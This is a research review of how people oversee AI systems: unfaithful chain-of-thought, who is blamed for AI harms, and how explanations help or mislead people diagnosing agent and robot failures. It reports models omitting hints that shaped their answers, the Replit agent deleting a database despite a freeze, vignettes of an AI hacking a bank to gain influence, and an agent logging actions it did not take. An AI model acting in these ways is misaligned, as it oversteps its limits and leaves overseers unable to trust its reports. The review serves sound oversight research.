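Researchers often test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of cases where it influenced their answer, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 to 90 percent. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to follow a source document but sometimes overrode it. Claude usually argued in its text that the source was misinformation,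 while GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning the override. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) partly defends such texts, arguing that some are merely incomplete. When researchers allowed 16 attempts, one model's rate of faithful texts rose to almost 90 percent for one type of hint, but other models stayed below 50 percent and the rate improved little for other types of hint. An overseer normally sees only one attempt, so an incomplete text may mislead her as much as an unfaithful one.

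*State over Tokens* explains how a text can help a model reach an answer without recording how the model reached it. Each number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 follows from the earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program needs the first five to compute 42, but they don't record the rule. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads, so that 15 on the page meant 5. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might also work differently for a model than for its readers. The example shows only that this is possible. A simple shift in what the model was likely to write next would be enough to explain what happened in the sprint question.

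A reader who suspects that the written reasoning leaves something out has to look beyond the text. The bank could submit the same application with only the age changed. If the decision changes, age influenced it, whatever reason the text gives.

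## Whom or what do people name as the cause when an AI system does harm?

Resubmitting a loan application with only the age changed can show that age made a difference. But most harms have many such factors, and an overseer who has found them all still has to decide which one or few to name as the cause. Psychologists call this *cause selection*. For example, the Replit agent's commands, the shared database and the lack of an enforceable freeze all contributed to the deletion, but a headline can usually name only one.

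Courts face the same problem, because the but-for test identifies more causes than anyone would hold responsible. Even Lemkin's decision to use the agent counts as a cause under this test. Carro and Lagnado argue, as many legal theorists have, that courts therefore often rely on common sense to decide legal causation. If so, the way people ordinarily select causes can affect who is held liable.

### What makes one cause stand out

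People tend to name the event closest to the harm as its cause. If one person's act leads to a second person's act, which leads to an injury, people usually rate the second person as more of a cause. According to research that Carro and Lagnado review, this tendency almost disappears when the first person broke a rule and the second didn't. People also give more weight to intended acts and acts with foreseeable results than to accidents and physical events. When a natural event and a deliberate human act both contribute to a harm, people tend to name the human act.

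These habits would lead most readers of the Replit story to name the agent. Its commands came last, they broke the freeze, and the word "panicked" suggested a mind behind them. The shared database was an earlier design choice that nobody made with a deletion in mind. But psychologists established these habits using stories about people and natural events, and an AI system is neither. Readers might treat it like a person carrying out an order, or like a natural event such as a falling branch.

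### The hacked bank accounts

In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" and does not mention hacking. Participants in Study 1 rated the AI system higher than Brown, by similar margins, on causality (80.4 to 42.2), blame (78.4 to 45.0) and foreseeability (67.9 to 38.1).

The system's closeness to the harm could explain these ratings, because the system did the hacking. Norms and intention could also explain them, because Brown's request was innocent and the story describes the system as choosing to commit a crime. When participants explained their ratings in their own words, 26 percent of the responses mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20 percent mentioned autonomy and 18 percent mentioned a broken norm.

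Study 2 separated some of these possibilities by changing what Brown did. In one version he ordered the system to hack the bank, and in another he asked it only to make money. In the third he made no request and only mentioned that he had political projects and wanted campaign funds. The system then inferred that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank to get it.

| What Brown did | Causality: Brown | Causality: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
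|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Asked for money | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Mentioned his political plans | 48.1 | 78.2 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The system did the hacking in every version, so closeness to the loss can't alone explain the ratings. When Brown ordered the crime, people rated him as more of a cause than the system, although he was further from the loss. In an earlier experiment with two humans in similar roles, the person who carried out the act generally scored higher than the one who instigated it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI system as being under Brown's control. They didn't treat it as a mere tool, though, since it still scored 62.2. It also mattered little whether the system chose only the means or the goal as well, since none of the differences between the last two rows is significant.

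Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people for Study 2 but list final groups of 54, 56 and 52, which add up to 162. Some of their tests for the first group imply 55 people rather than 54, and the group's averages vary slightly as a result. Three extra people can't have produced the main result, because even if they were all in the first group and gave the most extreme ratings possible, removing them would only reduce Brown's lead from 20 points to about 15. Study 3 has a similar problem, with stated groups of 78 and 82 but some tests that imply 82 and 86. Small differences in these studies therefore deserve some caution.

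### Swapping the human and the AI

In Study 3, the AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. It either ordered him to hack the bank or told him to make money, in which case he chose the crime himself. The table compares the causality ratings with those from Study 2.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| "Hack the bank" | Brown: 82.0 | AI: 62.2 |
| "Hack the bank" | AI: 56.3 | Brown: 84.4 |
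| "Make money" | Brown: 50.9 | AI: 79.5 |
| "Make money" | AI: 27.4 | Brown: 92.7 |

When the instruction was to hack the bank, Brown scored higher than the AI system in both positions. When the instruction was only to make money, the one who chose the crime scored higher, whether human or AI. But in all four positions, people scored the human 13 to 26 points higher than the AI system for doing the same thing.

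The comparison has two weaknesses. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the average age was 38 in Study 2 and 45 in Study 3. The swapped stories are also strange, because in them the AI system wants to pay for its own political campaign. Participants who found this hard to believe may have given the system a low score for that reason. Neither problem looks large enough to explain a difference that appears in every position, but a better design would assign people to the four stories at random.

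### A negligent developer and a machine in two parts

Study 4 returned to the original roles and added the company that developed the system. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where he asked for money, the developer had failed to do adequate security tests, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the system worked. Participants again rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, so a low rating means they thought the losses depended heavily on that party.

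| | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hacking: causality | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Brown ordered the hacking: likelihood of loss without this party | 58.8 | 23.8 | 28.7 |
| Brown asked for money: causality | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Brown asked for money: likelihood of loss without this party | 57.4 | 18.7 | 27.5 |

The developer scored about 80 for causality in both stories, despite being furthest from the theft. Some legal scholars fear a "responsibility gap", in which no human answers for what an autonomous system does. Carro and Lagnado read their results as evidence against such a gap, since people still held humans responsible. But the developer did something wrong in both stories, so the results don't show whether people would also name a developer that had tested its system properly, which is when a gap would be most likely.

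Carro and Lagnado also conclude that the developer's presence reduced Brown's role. When Brown asked for money, his causality score was 50.9 in Study 2, which had no developer, and 38.1 in Study 4, which had one. However, the Study 2 story also included his wish to fund a political campaign, which the Study 4 story left out. Study 1 told almost the same story with neither the campaign nor the developer, and Brown scored 42.2. Compared with that, the developer made little difference to his score.

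Study 5 split the AI system into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an agentic tool, which carried them out. When Brown had asked only for money, the tool scored 78.4 for causality and the language model 68.7, although the model had turned his request into a plan to hack a bank. People seem to see the part closer to the harm as more of a cause, as they do when two people are involved. When Brown had ordered the hacking, he scored 88.7 and both parts scored below 60.

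When the AI system was described as two parts, a language model and a tool, the language model's causality score was 68.7, compared with 79.5 for the undivided system. The tool scored nearly as high as the undivided system, and the two parts averaged 73.5, so it would be premature to tell companies that they can reduce blame for a product by describing it in pieces. The fall in Brown's score to 25.0 is better supported, because 25.0 is also well below his score in Study 1.

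### Applying the but-for test

In the basic story, both Brown and the AI system are causes under the but-for test. The accounts would have been safe if Brown had not made the request that triggered the breach, or if the system had chosen a lawful way to make money. The developer in Study 4 is harder to judge. Experts in the story believed that the failure could have been anticipated with proper tests, but the developer's failure to run them is a but-for cause only if someone would have acted on the results.

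Participants didn't apply the test this way. In Study 1, they rated the likelihood of the losses at 16 without the AI system and 38 without Brown, as though the theft might well have happened without his request. In Study 4, participants rated the likelihood without Brown at 59 even when he had ordered the hacking, yet they gave him 86 for causality, the highest score in that story. In Study 2, where he gave the same order but the story had no developer, participants rated the likelihood without him at only 24.

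People may have considered whether a theft like this would have happened eventually. If a company releases a system to millions of users and it can rob banks, someone else would probably have used it for that sooner or later. That is sensible reasoning about risk, but the legal test concerns the particular loss that occurred, with the rest of the story held fixed. A juror who confused the two questions could excuse almost anyone who misuses a dangerous product. The experimenters could check for this confusion by asking about "the money taken from these accounts on this day" instead of the outcome in general.

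### Which judgements are mistakes?

People can name one real cause and leave out another without making a mistake. A bank that wants its money back may name the developer because the developer can pay, while the police may name Brown. A judgement is a mistake if it conflicts with the facts, or if it changes when nothing relevant has changed.

When Brown mentioned his political plans, people gave him a blame score of 49, as much as when he had asked for money. Yet he asked for nothing, broke no rule and could hardly have expected a bank robbery. His remarks did trigger the system's behaviour in the story, which justifies some score for causality, but it is hard to see what justifies that much blame. Some participants may have chosen a number near the middle because they were unsure.

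The role swap is the hardest case, because people call the human more of a cause whether the human gives the instruction or carries it out, even though the instruction and the crime are the same. People may reasonably think that an instruction has more influence on a machine built to follow instructions, which would explain the apparent inconsistency. A person who hears "make money" from a chatbot has little reason to obey, so his decision to rob a bank is more his own. He can also understand that theft is wrong and refuse, and the law expects him to.

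This defence explains the blame scores better than the causality scores. If people had thought an AI system's instruction mattered less to the outcome, they should have rated the theft as clearly more likely to happen without it. Those ratings rose only slightly, from 24 to 31 for the order to hack and from 41 to 46 for the request to make money, and neither change was significant. But the same people's causality scores for whoever gave the instruction fell by 26 and 24 points. Participants probably used the word "cause" partly to say who should answer for the theft.

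The ratings are therefore defensible as judgements of responsibility, but not as estimates of how much the theft depended on each party. An investigator who used them to decide what to fix would pay too little attention to the machine. Nobody in Study 3 saw both arrangements. Showing people both stories and asking whether they stand by the difference in ratings would help to establish whether it reflects a considered view or an oversight.

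### Do people think machines act for a purpose?

Carro and Lagnado wrote the AI system's intentions into their stories, with phrases such as "took the initiative". In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) let people supply their own explanations. Fifty-four people each watched seven of 14 short animations in which a blue car did things such as stop at a crossing or brake when a ball rolled into the road. Half read that it was a "self-driving car" and half that it was a "car". They described what the car did, explained why it acted this way to reach its goal and how its surroundings influenced it, and described changes that would have made it act differently.

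Another 382 people then rated 986 of these texts, not including the plain descriptions. They judged how much each text was about the car's purposes (its goals, desires or intentions), and how satisfying, detailed and complete it was. Texts rated as more about the car's purposes also got higher quality ratings, and this predicted quality better than references to other road users or traffic laws did. Texts about a "self-driving car" mentioned purposes as much as texts about a "car", and got similar quality ratings.

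Some people mentioned purposes even when asked only to describe what the car did. Gyevnar and colleagues counted phrases expressing purpose in 138 of the 361 descriptions, or 38 percent. They included "need to" and "have to", which don't always express a purpose, so the true share may be lower.

Texts that described how events could have gone differently got lower ratings, although users of the drink-driving app had preferred counterfactual explanations. The difference was small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. It may also come from the task, since the writers had to invent changes to the scene rather than explain the car's behaviour, but the raters judged their texts as explanations.

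None of the animations showed an accident, and the ratings measure satisfaction, not understanding. Still, the study helps explain why talk of the Replit agent's "panic" spread so readily. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could describe an accident in terms of what its car "wanted" to draw attention away from the designers, though they did not test whether this works.

### Do people blame machines more than humans, or less?

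Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people blame AI systems more than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two studies of driving. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. In the other, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

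The findings that Carro and Lagnado review are similarly mixed. People blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. They blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same farming decision, and they judged humans and AI systems about equally in health care. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) also found that people assigned similar levels of blame and causal responsibility to humans and AI systems involved in bail decisions.

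Some of this disagreement arises because researchers make different comparisons. They can put a human and a machine in one story and ask who deserves more blame, or they can tell the story twice, once with a human and once with a machine in the same role. The two comparisons gave opposite results for the bank story. The AI system that chose to hack the bank got more blame than the man who had asked it for money (73.8 against 49.7), but less than a man who made the same choice in the other version of the story (93.9).

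People may also expect different things from humans than from machines, which could explain the result for moral dilemmas. Individuals also disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) sorted participants by how they justified their ratings, and found that their stance on this question was the most important influence on how much they blamed the AI system. An average blame rating near the middle of the scale may therefore be close to few people's own ratings.

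*Blaming Humans and Machines* found that people who refused to blame software also tended to blame its developer less, while people who stressed the AI system's agency blamed developers more. When people can rate each party separately, blaming one more doesn't require blaming another less, but in a trial it often does.

### Where the blame goes when a machine can't bear it

Under current American law, an AI system can't be at fault, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign any fault they would otherwise have given it. They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests of carelessness, foreseeability and but-for causation, then gave each of them two of four stories, including one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system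 itself. They then learned that the system could not be at fault, and divided it again among the other three.

At first, 36 percent of participants assigned the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. Participants did so in 37 percent of judgements about the data loss, but in only 10 percent of those about a harmful weight-loss plan. One participant assigned the system 65 percent of the fault for the deletion because it hadn't checked with anyone first.

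These mock jurors seem much less willing to blame a machine than the participants in the bank study. Those participants could give the AI system 80 without taking anything from Brown, whereas the jurors had to take its share from someone else. The jurors had also just learned to ask whether a party had shown reasonable care, a standard that fits people and companies better than software, and none of their stories described a machine deliberately choosing a crime.

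Three participants who judged a story about a leaked manuscript began with identical divisions but changed them in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A gave the system's whole share to the company that deployed it, much as the law adds an employee's fault to the employer's. B kept the other three in the same proportions, as American law usually does when someone can't pay their share. Both choices are defensible. C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, without any new information about either.

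In 73 percent of cases where participants had given the AI system some fault, at least part of that fault moved to the victim or the user. Most of these participants responded much like B. The victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share, as with C, in only 27 percent of cases. Some of those changes may be noise, since people seldom give exactly the same numbers twice, and a deviation of 1.5 points was enough to count when the system's share had been 15 percent. But even small changes can be expensive, because under a rule called contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

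Participants were more consistent about which party was more at fault than about how much fault each party had. Nguyen and colleagues asked them whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. In 84 percent of the relevant pairs, the party that met more of these conditions got at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But two parties that met the same conditions got shares within ten points of each other only 37 percent of the time. A court can probably trust a lay person's ranking of the parties more than the percentages they assign.

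### Does the wording of an account change who gets the blame?

In accidents that don't involve machines, the wording of a description can affect how much people blame the person involved. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people read about a woman reaching for a napkin near a candle. Those who read that she "toppled the candle" assigned her more blame and financial liability than those who read that "the candle toppled". Other researchers have since replicated the result.

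*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports a similar effect for an AI system that made a picture. People assigned the system more responsibility when the text described it as an artist than when the text described it as a human artist's tool. This finding concerns credit, and the two descriptions differed in much more than grammar.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) is the closest test involving a harm. Petersen and Almor told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous home cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the text put more emphasis on the company that created it. The students rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100.

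| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

On average, students held the AI system about equally responsible whether or not the text presented it as an agent. Petersen and Almor found effects only when their statistical models accounted for the students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the system more responsible when the text presented it as an agent, and those with more experience did not. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.032).

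They also conclude that the agent wording made everyone hold the company less responsible, and warn that even experienced people could be misled. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their averages, in which people held the company slightly more responsible with the agent wording. In their model, the effect of wording and its interaction with experience also have opposite signs, which suggests that the effect changed direction as experience increased. Only the agent version used the word "error", so the two texts differed in content as well as grammar.

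Ratings varied much more between the students than between the texts. The quarter of students with the least AI experience gave the system an average responsibility rating of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. The most common rating was 0, but 11 students gave the system 100.

The candle experiment's result may not carry over because its two sentences left readers to decide how much the woman was at fault, while readers of the Dr. A.I. story already knew that a company had built the product and faced a lawsuit. Wording might matter more in an account that never mentions the company. The bank stories would allow a stronger test because they describe a system that "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Researchers could replace those phrases with a plain list of the commands the system ran, keep the other facts the same, and see whether the system's causality score stays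 near 80.

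## Do explanations help people find out why an agent or robot failed?

A *diagnosis* names the technical cause of a failure, so unlike a rating of blame, it can be right or wrong. If a robot can't find a milk carton because a researcher has hidden it behind a box, the correct diagnosis is that the box is hiding the carton. In most experiments on diagnosis, explanations helped people considerably, though often because the explanation nearly stated the answer.

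### One failure explained in three ways

Suppose a home robot fetches an elderly man's pill box from a shelf every evening. One evening it stops at the shelf, raises its arm, lowers it again and comes back with nothing. His daughter has put a vase next to the pill box, and the robot's gripper no longer fits between them. The robot could give at least three explanations:

| Content | Explanation |
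|---|---|
| What failed | "I could not pick up the pill box." |
| The conditions under which it failed | "I found the pill box but could not pick it up, because the vase leaves no room for my gripper." |
| What would have made it succeed | "I would have picked up the pill box if the vase had been 10 centimetres further away." |

The man already knows that the robot didn't pick up the pill box. If he hears only that, he may suspect a flat battery or a broken arm, and if he fetches the pills himself, the robot will fail again tomorrow. He learns the cause from the explanation that mentions the conditions. He also learns that the robot found the box, so he doesn't need to check the camera. He still has to work out the remedy, which is easy here but might not be with a software fault. The counterfactual gives him a remedy, but he can't tell from it whether moving the pill box to an emptier shelf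 would work just as well.

### Why "I could not pick it up" is not enough

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested the first two kinds of content on 70 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. A simulated robot had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and failed for one of six reasons, each with one correct fix. Participants first diagnosed six failures without explanations, then 12 more, either with one of four kinds of explanation or again without any.

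When an object was hidden, one group read only that the robot could not find it. Another group also read the context, "because the object is hidden from view". Two other groups each read one of these explanations plus some history, namely that the robot had finished scanning the objects around it.

People who learned the context improved significantly more at naming the cause than people who learned only which action had failed. They were clearly better at choosing a fix only when compared with people who received no explanation. But *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier paper on the same approach, found that learning the context helped people choose a fix more than learning only which action had failed.

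The case for including history is weaker. Das and colleagues recommend combining it with context because that combination scored highest. But they report significant advantages for history only over no explanation, and none for the combination over context alone. With 13 to 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The combination was especially useful when the cause was a fault inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the pictures. For these failures, it significantly improved people's choice of fix compared with no explanation. For visible problems, such as an object out of reach, it helped people name the cause but had no clear effect on their choice of fix. The researchers excluded ten participants who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help, so the results apply to people who can't already do this.

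In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network generated the explanations from data about the robot's state. These explanations improved diagnosis about as much as those the researchers wrote, even though the robot had moved from the kitchen to an office that was not in the network's training data.

### Helping a real robot

A user standing next to a robot has to act on its explanation as well as understand it. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) asked 55 people who had never physically worked with a robot to fill a shelf with one. Over four rounds, the robot failed to pick up some objects, could not carry others because they were too heavy, and could not reach the right shelf for others.

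When the robot couldn't reach the destination, the short message was "I can't place the object", followed by "Place it for me". The medium message added that the destination was out of reach. The full message also said that the robot could carry the object, and asked the person to put it on "the shelf location that is out of my reach".

| Objects put in the right place | Short message | Full message |
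|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 of 11 people | 20 of 33 people |
| Round 3 | 2 of 11 people | 8 of 11 people |
| Round 4 | 2 of 11 people | 8 of 11 people |

Many people who heard the short message probably put the object on the upper shelf when it belonged on the lower one. Seeing the same failure again didn't help them. Unlike the other messages, the full message included some history and a more precise request. The request alone could explain the improvement, because it told people where the object should go.

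When the robot couldn't pick something up, everyone in the first round who heard the short or full message solved the problem. The request "Hand it to me" was enough, so a person could solve it without knowing why the robot had failed.

With heavy objects, six of the 11 people who heard the medium message succeeded in the first round, compared with nine of 11 who heard the short message and 32 of 33 who heard the full one. Khanna and colleagues conclude that extra information can hinder people if it doesn't point to a solution. That may be true, but the short and medium groups differed by only three people, and nearly everyone in both groups succeeded in later rounds. How much explanation people heard in the first round made no significant difference to their satisfaction.

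Other studies of robot failure measure only what people like. Taschdjian (2020), in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, asked 120 people to choose the best explanation for a robot that had folded a shirt inside out. They preferred text to icons or charts, and especially liked text that compared the shirt with the owner's other shirts, which had labels inside their collars. But each person saw only one type of explanation, so the study can't show that people prefer a comparison to a plain statement of the cause. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), 63.9 percent of users wanted a medical robot to tell them what was going on after it failed to fetch items correctly. *REX* (2024) measured trust and satisfaction after robots repaired their own mistakes.

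### A picture of the world in which the agent would have succeeded

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested the third kind of content, using images instead of sentences. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward. Some of these agents also have a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The researchers added a reverse world model, which predicts what the scene looked like before the action.

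Suppose the agent faced scene *s* and took action *a*, but the user wanted action *b*. The software then works in two steps:

1. The ordinary world model predicts *s′*, the scene that would have followed if the agent had done *b* in *s*.
2. The reverse model takes *s′* and *b* and generates *r*, a scene that would normally have come before them.

The user sees *r* next to *s*. In the pill box example, *r* might show the shelf without the vase. The two scenes differ because the reverse model learned from the same recordings as the agent, played backwards, and in those recordings everything stood in its usual place. The method doesn't check that the agent would have chosen *b* in scene *r*, so the image is an untested prediction about the agent.

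Seventy people recruited through Prolific investigated why an agent in a simple video game had failed to make coffee properly. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone watched a video and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 people, each snapshot came with a generated image of the scene the agent would have needed. The 33 controls saw no generated images. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 6 percent chance of being right.

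| Correct diagnoses | With generated images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

People with the images took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per scenario, but reported significantly more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. Ratings and accuracy improved together, unlike in several of the experiments on loans and drink-driving.

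Only one of the 33 people in the control group correctly identified the removal of the unneeded object as the cause of the failure, fewer than would be expected from guessing. The object wasn't part of the recipe, so people had good reason to think it was irrelevant, but the agent had learned in a kitchen that always contained it and performed badly without it. An overseer who considers what a sensible robot would need may miss such a cause. Even with the images, 27 of 37 people missed it.

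The images made the task much easier than most real diagnosis. The researchers deliberately trained the agents in surroundings that never changed, so an image of the scene an agent needed would closely resemble the kitchen before anyone had tampered with it, and participants could look for the difference between two pictures. An ordinary photograph of the undisturbed kitchen might have helped just as much, but no group received one. The researchers also made sure the snapshots included the moment when the agent first went wrong, whereas a user at home would have to find that moment. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use the images to rearrange a robot's surroundings so that it succeeds, but they didn't test this.

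### Finding the cause in an agent's log

A language-model agent leaves a log of the text it wrote, the commands it ran and the results it received, but the cause of a failure often comes well before the failure becomes visible. *AgentTether* (2026) examined failed runs on simulated banking tasks and looked for the earliest required step that the agent got wrong. That step came before the visible failure in 62 of 78 runs, and the typical distance across the runs was four required steps. Someone who reads only the end of the log will usually miss the cause.

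Finding the cause of a failure by reading full logs takes a long time. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three people went through logs of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together, and identified the agent and the step responsible. They spent between 23 and 31 hours each, were unsure about some cases and disagreed about others. Often more than one agent had made a mistake, so they had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

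The study closest to the position of a lay overseer is *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026). Ten software developers and ten people in jobs such as design and product management diagnosed failures of a coding agent. For one failure, they had only the log. For another, they could also ask a chatbot of their choice to explain it. For a third, they received a structured report with a diagram of the agent's steps, an account of the cause and recommended fixes.

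| | Log only | Log and chatbot | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical: cause identified | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Non-technical: minutes taken | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Developers: cause identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: minutes taken | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

If these figures are right, people without technical training who read the report did better than developers who read the log. But each person saw only one failure in each condition. If ten people's answers were each marked right or wrong, the average would be a multiple of ten percent, so it couldn't be 18 percent. Joshi must have given partial credit, but doesn't explain how. The paper also counts only one planning failure among the 32 it collected, but later attributes 43.8 percent of failures to planning.

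The failures were also simpler than the Replit deletion. In 18 of the 32, the agent ran out of permitted attempts without making progress, and the researcher had limited some runs to one or two attempts. Because the report included a diagnosis, readers mostly had to recognise and repeat it. Such a report is still useful to an overseer if the diagnosis is correct. The software that categorised the failures for these reports got 26 of the 32 right.

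Experiments with more technical participants also found that organised displays help. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 developers 20 minutes to find what had gone wrong in a system of several agents. The developers found an average of 2.25 failures with plain logs and 3.67 with a summary that let them move from the overall plan to single operations. The study had no list of correct answers, so some of the extra failures may not have been real. Developers who used the summary agreed with one another more often, which is encouraging, but the summary marked certain steps as failed, which could have led them all to the same places.

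In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. These questions had correct answers. A new visual display reduced the average time per question from 145 to 90 seconds and raised accuracy from 80 to 93 percent. But most of the questions required people only to look up a fact, and they were told where to look, so someone could answer them all and still not know why the agent failed.

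### When nobody has said that anything failed

In all the experiments on robots, and most of those on logs, people knew that something had gone wrong. A robot that comes back without the pill box has obviously failed, but a language-model agent can return a wrong answer that looks fine. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser and describes each step it takes. The first 12 participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with such agents. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in an online food order, although the browser showed only two.

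The researchers tried three kinds of summary with another 12 people, who had to decide whether the agent's answer to a question was correct. People found the most errors with a summary organised around what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing out that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

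Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who had missed one with the older display. With so few participants, the size of that effect is uncertain. A caseworker using such an interface might approve a wrong decision sooner, and with fewer doubts, than one who had to read through the log.

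## What happens when the explanation is wrong?

Most of the explanations in the experiments on robots and agents were true, but overseers can't assume that an explanation will be. An explanation can misstate why a system did something, even if what the system did was right. It can also give plausible reasons for a wrong output. In studies of both kinds of faulty explanation, people usually failed to notice the fault or did not correct for it.

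### Moving the highlight

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) falsified explanations by exact amounts to find out how much accuracy matters. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI system would label each line A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the line, where a peak meant A and a dip meant B. The rest of the line had random peaks and dips of about the same size, so people couldn't find the important stretch by eye. A coloured highlight, in the style of feature importance, showed them where to look. No real AI system produced the labels, so the researchers could know what a fully correct explanation was.

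One group saw the highlight centred on the right stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place. Everyone practised on 20 lines, learning the system's label after each prediction, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would have scored 50 percent.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
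|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When the highlight was 70 percent right, people did little better than guessing, and lowering its accuracy further had no clear effect. The effect of going from 100 to 85 percent is uncertain. The best estimate is a loss of 6.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

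The averages obscure large differences between people. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others stayed near chance. With highlights that were 70 or 55 percent correct, nobody got more than 15. The false highlights seem to have stopped people from learning the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. This is plausible because the shape under a shifted highlight would often have contradicted the feedback.

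People's sense of their own understanding fell much less than their ability to predict. With fully correct highlights, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the system worked. Agreement was still 40 percent with highlights that were 70 percent correct and 37 percent with highlights that were 55 percent correct, although these groups could barely predict anything. People's ratings of their understanding correlated with their accuracy only in the group with correct highlights, so an overseer's feeling that she understands an explanation is weak evidence that it is true.

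Each participant saw highlights that were all wrong by the same amount. An overseer is more likely to see explanations that are usually right but occasionally badly wrong, and those errors might be harder to notice. No group worked without highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the shifted ones misled people or just didn't help. Baer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spitzer and others in which people classified buildings by architectural style. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, even when they later worked alone.

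### A car that drives well and explains badly

Robert Kaufman and colleagues tested false explanations in a setting closer to physical harm. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), people took simulated rides in a self-driving car that explained what it was doing and why. Some explanations were accurate, some gave the wrong "why", and some got both the "what" and the "why" wrong. The quality of the driving stayed the same, so any difference in people's reactions came from the explanations.

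When both parts of the explanation were wrong, people's comfort with relying on the car seemed to depend on the size of the error, not on the driving conditions. When only the "why" was wrong, the difficulty and danger of the drive affected their comfort more than they did with accurate explanations. Confidence in the car's driving followed a similar pattern. Satisfaction followed a different one, and people may have been more forgiving of the worst explanations when the driving was difficult. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025), the dissertation that includes this study, concludes that the effect of an error on trust depends on the driving context.

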